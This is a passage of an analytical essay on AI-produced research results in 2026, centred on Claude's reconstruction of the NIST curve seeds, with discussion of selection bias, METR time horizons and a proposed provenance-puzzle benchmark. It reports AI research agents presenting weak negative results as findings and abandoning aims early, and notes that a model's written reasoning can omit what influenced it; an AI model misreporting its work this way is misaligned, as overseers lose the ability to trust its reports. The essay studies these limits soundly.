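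One algorithm is enough to disprove ETH, just as one clock reading is enough to explain a seed. Anyone can test the clock reading by running a generator, but the algorithm's speed can't be tested by running it. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Only the proof can therefore establish the algorithm's speed, and it has to cover formulas of every length, including those too long for anyone to write down.

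OpenAI supplied that proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical argument. Szeider also checked the formal statement and found it correct. The statement has a slightly weaker bound, which still disproves the hypothesis.

The result has no practical use for solving logic problems, but it matters for theory. Researchers had used ETH and SETH to conclude that computers can't solve many other problems quickly. Those conclusions have lost their support, although Fortnow points out that they may still be true. He also says that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem and doesn't come close to a fast method for all problems of this type.

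Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that the company's model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The company describes this model and the one that traced the seeds only as internal research versions, so it is unclear whether they are the same. At 100 tokens a second, one copy of a model would take about 39 hours to write 14 million tokens, nearly 80 times the half hour the seeds took.

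The two problems also differ in how strongly past failures suggested that they were hard. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, published a two-year-old draft listing reasons to believe that certain problems have no fast algorithm. The first is that many people had looked for one, which he called "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". Past failures were strong evidence in the case of 3-SAT, because specialists had competed for decades to lower the record, but weak evidence in the case of the seeds, because hardly anybody had been looking.

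People who did look for the origin of the seeds knew it existed, because somebody had made them, whereas many researchers expected that there was nothing to find with 3-SAT. Gasarch describes a blind spot of his own in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). In October OpenAI found a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n²·²⁵ steps. Gasarch thought that somebody might improve on 2.25, or that a long wait without improvement would suggest it was the best possible. It hadn't occurred to him that anyone would prove that it was, but OpenAI did so the next month for arithmetic circuits, a mathematical model of calculation. Proving such a limit requires ruling out every method of the relevant kind, including those nobody has thought of.

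### Who supplied the ideas

On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. Each possible link in a network has a weight, and the problem is to connect all the points with the smallest total weight. Their method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of links. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades.

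The gain in speed is again mostly theoretical. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published an algorithm that was already within a factor of about four, at most, of linear time for any network that could exist. Two years later Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but they could not work out how fast that was. If the new method only compares link weights with one another, as theirs does, then their algorithm has always run in linear time, though nobody had proved it.

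Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They said their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported this in his November post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Researchers normally have reason to claim a paper's ideas for themselves, so this is better evidence of a model's contribution than a company's praise for its own product. The evidence for Claude's contribution to the seed reconstruction is less direct, and accounts differ on how to divide the credit between Claude and ten members of Anthropic's staff.

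People also contributed at different stages of the two results. They took a correct but presumably rough argument about spanning trees and made it readable. Their main known contribution to the seed result came at the start, when somebody chose the question and left Solinas's story out of it. That result needed little simplifying afterwards, because the explanation is just a clock reading and a candidate number.

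### A proof of 250,000 pages

The best-known result of the year came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. A formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never off by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The estimate is off by 38,263, well below the square root of a trillion, which is a million.

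The Riemann hypothesis is about the points where a certain function equals zero. Computers had checked more than ten trillion of these points without finding an exception, but mathematicians still didn't consider the question settled, because there are infinitely many points and an exception could lie beyond those checked. In the seed puzzle, a few hundred bytes of evidence were enough, because the chance that a single match was a coincidence was about 2⁻¹²¹, which made it practically conclusive.

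Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). Djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, credits him and internal Claude models jointly. Neither description shows how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge is a professional mathematician, so he could have guided the model on the mathematics, whereas Anthropic states that nobody gave such guidance for the core of its 3-SAT algorithm.

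The proof was more than 250,000 pages long, according to Harrison Dupré, and at first had no accompanying paper. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take about 520 days.

Yet checking the proof took about a day. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified the proof on 21 November in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written programs checked the proof.

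Andrew Sutherland (2026) published his own results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled without an error, and one independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes.

Regenerating a seed takes seconds and only a page of code, but checking either the seeds or the Riemann proof took very little effort compared with the work people had put into the problem. People still had to confirm that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis meant what Riemann meant. The seeds needed no interpretation, because the published numbers were the statement to be checked. Rerunning the NSA's generator also shows how a seed came about, whereas running a Lean checker shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true but not why.

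### How many problems fell

djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and then counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. The answer in early December 2026 was 32 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The earlier record for a single year was four. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI.

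A ranking by mentions favours old conjectures with well-known names, especially those that other papers assume to be true. It measures how much mathematicians write about a problem, which is only loosely related to how hard the problem is. But no AI company drew up the list, and the rise is far too large for the choice of list to explain. The seed puzzle would almost certainly not rank near the top, because it has mostly been discussed in blog posts, emails and a podcast.

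The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on 372 open problems. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) wrote that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced further in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He also noted that the model had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given, and that nothing in the release helped with P versus NP, the field's most famous open question.

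Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined it in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and had complete Lean proofs for 42%. By then it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech et al. considered normal for research mathematics. They estimated the cost, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000 per result. Half an hour at the HAWK project's rate would have cost about $800, so the seeds may have cost as much as an average theorem from this batch. The seeds are a small result because the mathematics is modest and little depended on the answer.

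The seeds most resemble counterexamples. A mathematician can sometimes disprove a general claim by producing a single object that violates it, which others then only have to check. Most AI results in mathematics are of other kinds, which suggests that the models are good at more than this kind of search and that the seeds are not a typical success. Leech and colleagues found that 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

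Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, doubts that the distinction means much. In May, an AI disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane, and this required an infinite family of counterexamples, which is close to a general proof. He also gives little weight to the complaint that AI only solves problems for which the necessary mathematics already exists, because he suspects this is true of 99% of all theorems. The same reply applies to the objection that Claude traced the seeds with methods from the 1980s.

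### Solving and understanding

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

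Mathematicians held this view long before AI could prove anything. *The fall of the theorem economy* (David Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult manuscript as a graduate student. His adviser then asked him for the intuition behind the proof, and he had none.

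The refutation of ETH supports the medalists' argument that understanding makes a result useful. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for the results released on 6 October, but expected mathematicians who understood the ideas to do new things with them. Within days of the refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had written simpler proofs. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the algorithm also gives a new way to simulate computations that depend on lucky guesses. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, to study the proof with Ryan Williams. A label on the site where Anthropic published its version still describes human understanding of the paper as "some parts".

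The seeds offer nothing comparable to build on. Terence Tao (2026), one of the medalists, wrote that most open problems anyone could state aren't worth attention because they reveal no further insight or connection. His example was calculating an extremely distant digit of pi. The seed puzzle was a poor problem by that test, since its answer explains a few published numbers and leads to no theory.

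But some people did want to know where the seeds came from, whereas nobody needs the distant digit of pi. Valsorda offered his bounty for the missing input, and he would have paid as readily for a line copied from an old backup as for a new method. The goal in a historical question like this is mostly to find the fact, so the medalists' objection is much weaker here.

Their worry about harm to the field also hardly applies to the seeds. Tao compares good open problems to a non-renewable resource and fears that AI is using them up. No student was going to write a thesis on the seeds, and Weis, who had put more work into the question than almost anyone, was on the team that claimed the prize. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which protests an October event at Caltech where participants were to work on open problems with AI, accuses the companies of leaving mathematicians to verify their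 results without pay. Valsorda did check the seeds himself, but he had invited the work, and Anthropic had published a program that made checking easy.

The letter's other accusation, that AI companies use mathematics as advertising, applies better to the seed reconstruction. Anthropic put Claude's name in the title of its post, and solving a puzzle about the NSA is good publicity whatever its scientific value.

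The medalists' point about proxies also applies here because most people who asked where the seeds came from wanted to know whether they could trust the curves, and they couldn't learn that from a clock reading. Valsorda still had to work out that the generator left the NSA with about 30 bits of choice, and then judge what somebody could have done with them.

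## How much can one success tell us about the model?

Claude's answer about the seeds is right, but a single right answer is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed. Suppose Anthropic asked its internal model one question, once, and got the answer. A model that solves only 5% of such puzzles could also have done this, with a one in twenty chance. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one try rules out only success rates below 5%. Ten successes in ten tries would rule out rates below 74%.

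### How Anthropic chose the case

The real evidence is probably weaker than that, because Anthropic presumably decided to publish only once it knew the outcome. Anthropic says it took up the question "to settle concerns about ECDSA". It wasn't presenting a test of the model, so it had no particular reason to count failures, but anyone who treats the case as a test needs that count. If the staff had given the model 20 old puzzles, with a 1 in 20 chance on each, the chance of at least one success would have been

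1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and 20 independent runs at a single puzzle would have given the same figure. Anthropic has published neither the number of puzzles nor the number of runs.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes the same problem with papers written by AI. Because these papers are cheap to produce, a developer can submit many of them to conferences and report only the acceptances.

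There probably weren't many puzzles to choose from. Few published numbers are as well known and as mysterious as the NIST seeds were, and with Weis on the team, the question was an obvious one to ask. If there were unreported failures, they were more likely earlier attempts at this puzzle than attempts at many others. Anthropic could still afford to measure a success rate. The cost of the HAWK attack implies roughly $800 per run, so a hundred runs would cost about $80,000.

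A low success rate would matter less on a task whose answers are easy to test. Answers about the seeds are, so a user could run the model repeatedly and discard every answer that failed. At one success in twenty, this would take 20 runs on average, or about ten hours and $16,000. Without such a test, the same model would be almost useless, because nobody could tell which of the twenty answers was right.

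### What rests on Anthropic's word

Valsorda confirmed the clock readings and the candidate numbers with his own program, but no program could confirm how Anthropic's team got them. Outsiders have only the company's word for the half hour, the omission of the passphrase story and how much of the work Claude did without help.

Readers can at least confirm the zeros in the binary-curve seeds. This makes it plausible that someone solved the puzzle the way Anthropic describes, but a person rather than Claude could have come up with each idea. There is no particular reason to doubt Anthropic's account, though. Ten named employees claimed the bounty, and another Claude model had already produced the harder attack on HAWK.

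Small omissions are more likely than a false story, and some would change how impressive the result is. The half hour might not include earlier sessions. The request might have mentioned software from the 1990s, which would have given away part of the answer. An employee might have encouraged the model to continue after a dead end, as the researcher did in the AES project. A transcript would settle most of these points. It might not fully explain why Claude chose its hypothesis, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced it.

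Anthropic may have a commercial reason to keep the transcript private, since rival developers can train their own models on the output of a stronger one. But an outside evaluator could read it in confidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently worked this way when it assessed how far AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The transcript of one session about numbers from the 1990s should need far less redaction.

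### Could a public model do it?

Outsiders can't rerun the October model, so they would have to test other models. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to reconstruct the seeds with a public model. The lack of published attempts is weak evidence either way, because less than two months have passed and few people would write up a failure to solve a puzzle whose answer is already known.

Outsiders have tried to repeat other work by Anthropic's unreleased models. In *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Vidoc Security tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. At least one of them reproduced the flaws in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD and in the cryptographic library Botan. Both had only partial success on two other programs. Vidoc sells security services, and its testers knew in advance that each program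 contained a flaw, which Anthropic's researchers could not have known when they started.

A repeat of the seed reconstruction would face a similar problem, because the answer has been online since 16 October. A model with web access can look it up, and a model trained since then may have memorised it. An older model without web access could still be tested fairly. Kirgis and colleagues were using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol by August 2026, so those versions can't have seen the answer in training. Such tests won't be possible for long, because companies retire old models. When METR (2026) updated its measurements in January, it had to leave out some models partly for that reason.

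The tester could also spoil the experiment by revealing what they already know. A request that mentions old C programs or suggests looking at the top bits gives away the hardest step. The fairest request would be the one Anthropic's employee used, but its full wording isn't public. The tester would also need many runs, since one failure is weak evidence, just as one success is.

### Half an hour against 25 years

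Faridi's headline pairs a "Decades-Old Mystery" with an answer in "Under 30 Minutes". The ratio of 25 years to half an hour, about 438,000, doesn't measure how much faster Claude was than people, because the 25 years are elapsed time and hardly anyone spent any of it working on the puzzle.

METR's time horizons are a better way to compare models with people. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives models a set of tasks, measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each one, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

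P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If β is 1, the chance on a task four times as long as the horizon is one in five.

The formula for a time horizon doesn't include the time the model takes. A task that takes a person 27 hours counts as a 27-hour task even if a model finishes it in twenty minutes. So the half hour Claude needed can't be compared with a time horizon.

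In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

To place the seed puzzle on this scale, somebody would have to estimate how long it would take a skilled person. METR often has to estimate too. In its January update, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts and uses a rough estimate if nobody succeeded.

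Ignoring failures would greatly lower the time estimate here. If ten cryptographers who had all heard Solinas's story tried the problem, one might think of a library generator anyway and finish in 6 hours, while the other nine hashed sentences for 160 hours each and gave up. The average time for a successful attempt would be 6 hours, but the group would have worked 1,446 hours to get one answer. The effect is much smaller in METR's data, where ErnestScribbler finds that counting failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The estimate would also depend on what the ten were told. With a hint that the seeds came from a C library generator, most of them might finish within a day or two.

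A puzzle that takes people 6 hours would be well within the abilities of public models, but one that takes 1,446 hours would be more than fifty times as long as the tasks they complete half the time, and Claude's success would be very surprising. There is no good way to choose between these figures without testing people on the puzzle.

Even a reliable estimate of how long the reconstruction would take a person would add only one task to the evidence. METR's January estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon used 228 tasks, and its confidence interval still ran from under three hours to over twelve. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, though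 difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Human time might also be a poor predictor of difficulty for a puzzle that depends on one good idea.

### Which research tasks are like this one?

Reconstructing the seeds suited a language model unusually well. All the evidence fit into a short message, the methods were decades old, and Claude could test any idea within moments by comparing bytes. Some other research problems are similar, such as identifying the checksum used in an undocumented file format or recovering the starting value behind a published simulation. The same model would probably do well on many of these.

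There is less reason to expect similar success in research that needs new measurements, or in which experts can disagree about whether an answer is right. One part of the seed puzzle is open to such disagreement, namely why the NSA's program skipped 11 usable candidates. The program kept ten others, so a rule would have to explain 21 decisions. A rule that predicted all of them would provide at most 21 bits of evidence, and someone who tried two million arbitrary rules could expect one to fit by luck. People would therefore have to judge whether a programmer might plausibly have written the rule. The seeds required no such judgment because each match is 160 bits long.

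Being able to check an answer conclusively doesn't guarantee finding one either. The B-163 seed and four base points are still unexplained, although anyone could test a proposed answer just as exactly.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. If they are right, the seed result is evidence only about how well AI does on the first kind of task.

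They point to a study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which Kapoor and Narayanan took part. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The agents could search the web, but the papers' findings were not yet online. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

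The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to the authors' own. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers pointed out the flaws, the agents added caveats and continued. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

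When reconstructing the seeds, Claude could drop an idea as soon as the bytes failed to match. The agents had to judge for themselves whether an approach had failed, and they judged badly.

METR has found a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

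METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on the other side. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as finding that AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. AI research involves plenty of open-ended judgment, so if models are speeding it up this much, their weakness on open-ended tasks can't be much of an obstacle.

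The seed case also suggests how a model can get around the weakness. "Where did these numbers come from?" is an open question with no obvious way to answer it, but Claude broke it into 34 specific guesses that a computer could test. The same approach may work for many open questions. And Kirgis and colleagues tested only two papers, using models from the summer and reviewers who knew that an AI had written the work.

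This reply is convincing about the speed of research but less so about the gap. People at Anthropic may be supplying the judgment while models do the rest, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell. Figures from other companies suggest that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

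Both sides could have predicted the seed result. Someone at Anthropic picked a question with a checkable answer, and the model answered it. It is not known whether the model would have thought of the question itself.

### A better test

Researchers could measure this ability directly with invented provenance puzzles. A tester would write a small program like one a programmer might have written decades ago, use it to produce some constants, and give the model only the constants and a page of background. The tester would know the answer, nothing about the puzzle would be online, and a computer could grade each attempt by regenerating the constants.

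Testers already invent cryptographic problems for this purpose. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5.2 Thinking* describes a signature scheme the company built, which resembles ECDSA but uses Pell curves instead of elliptic curves, with a prime chosen specially for the evaluation. A provenance puzzle would need the same care, but the model would have to reconstruct how someone made a number instead of attacking a scheme.

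The constants should come from many kinds of source. If they all came from a library generator and a clock, any model that had read about the NIST seeds would know where to look. Some should be hashes of sentences. Others should come from physical noise, for which the right response is to report that there is nothing to find. The noise constants would show how soon a model gives up and whether it claims an answer it doesn't have.

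Half of the puzzles would come with a letter from an honest witness who misremembers, as Solinas did. In a few others the witness should be right, because otherwise a model could do well by ignoring witnesses. If a false clue cut the success rate from 80% to 40%, a tester would need about 23 puzzles with a false clue and 23 without to have a good chance of detecting the drop. At $800 a run, running each puzzle once would cost about $37,000 per model. Several runs per puzzle would cost more but would show which puzzles a model solves reliably and which it solves by luck.

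Teams of cryptographers should get the same puzzles, with and without the false clue, and record their hours, including those spent on failed attempts. This would supply the human working time that is missing for the NIST seeds, so researchers could put puzzles of this type on METR's scale. It would be the expensive part, since paying 46 cryptographers $100 an hour for a 40-hour week would cost $184,000. Somebody would also have to make sure they didn't use AI.

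An outside group should run the test on both released and unreleased models, announce the number of puzzles and runs beforehand, and publish every result. The test would still cover only work with checkable answers. To find out whether a model can choose a good question, researchers could adapt the method of Kirgis and colleagues. They would give the model the starting material of an unpublished historical investigation and ask the investigators to judge the questions it chose to pursue.
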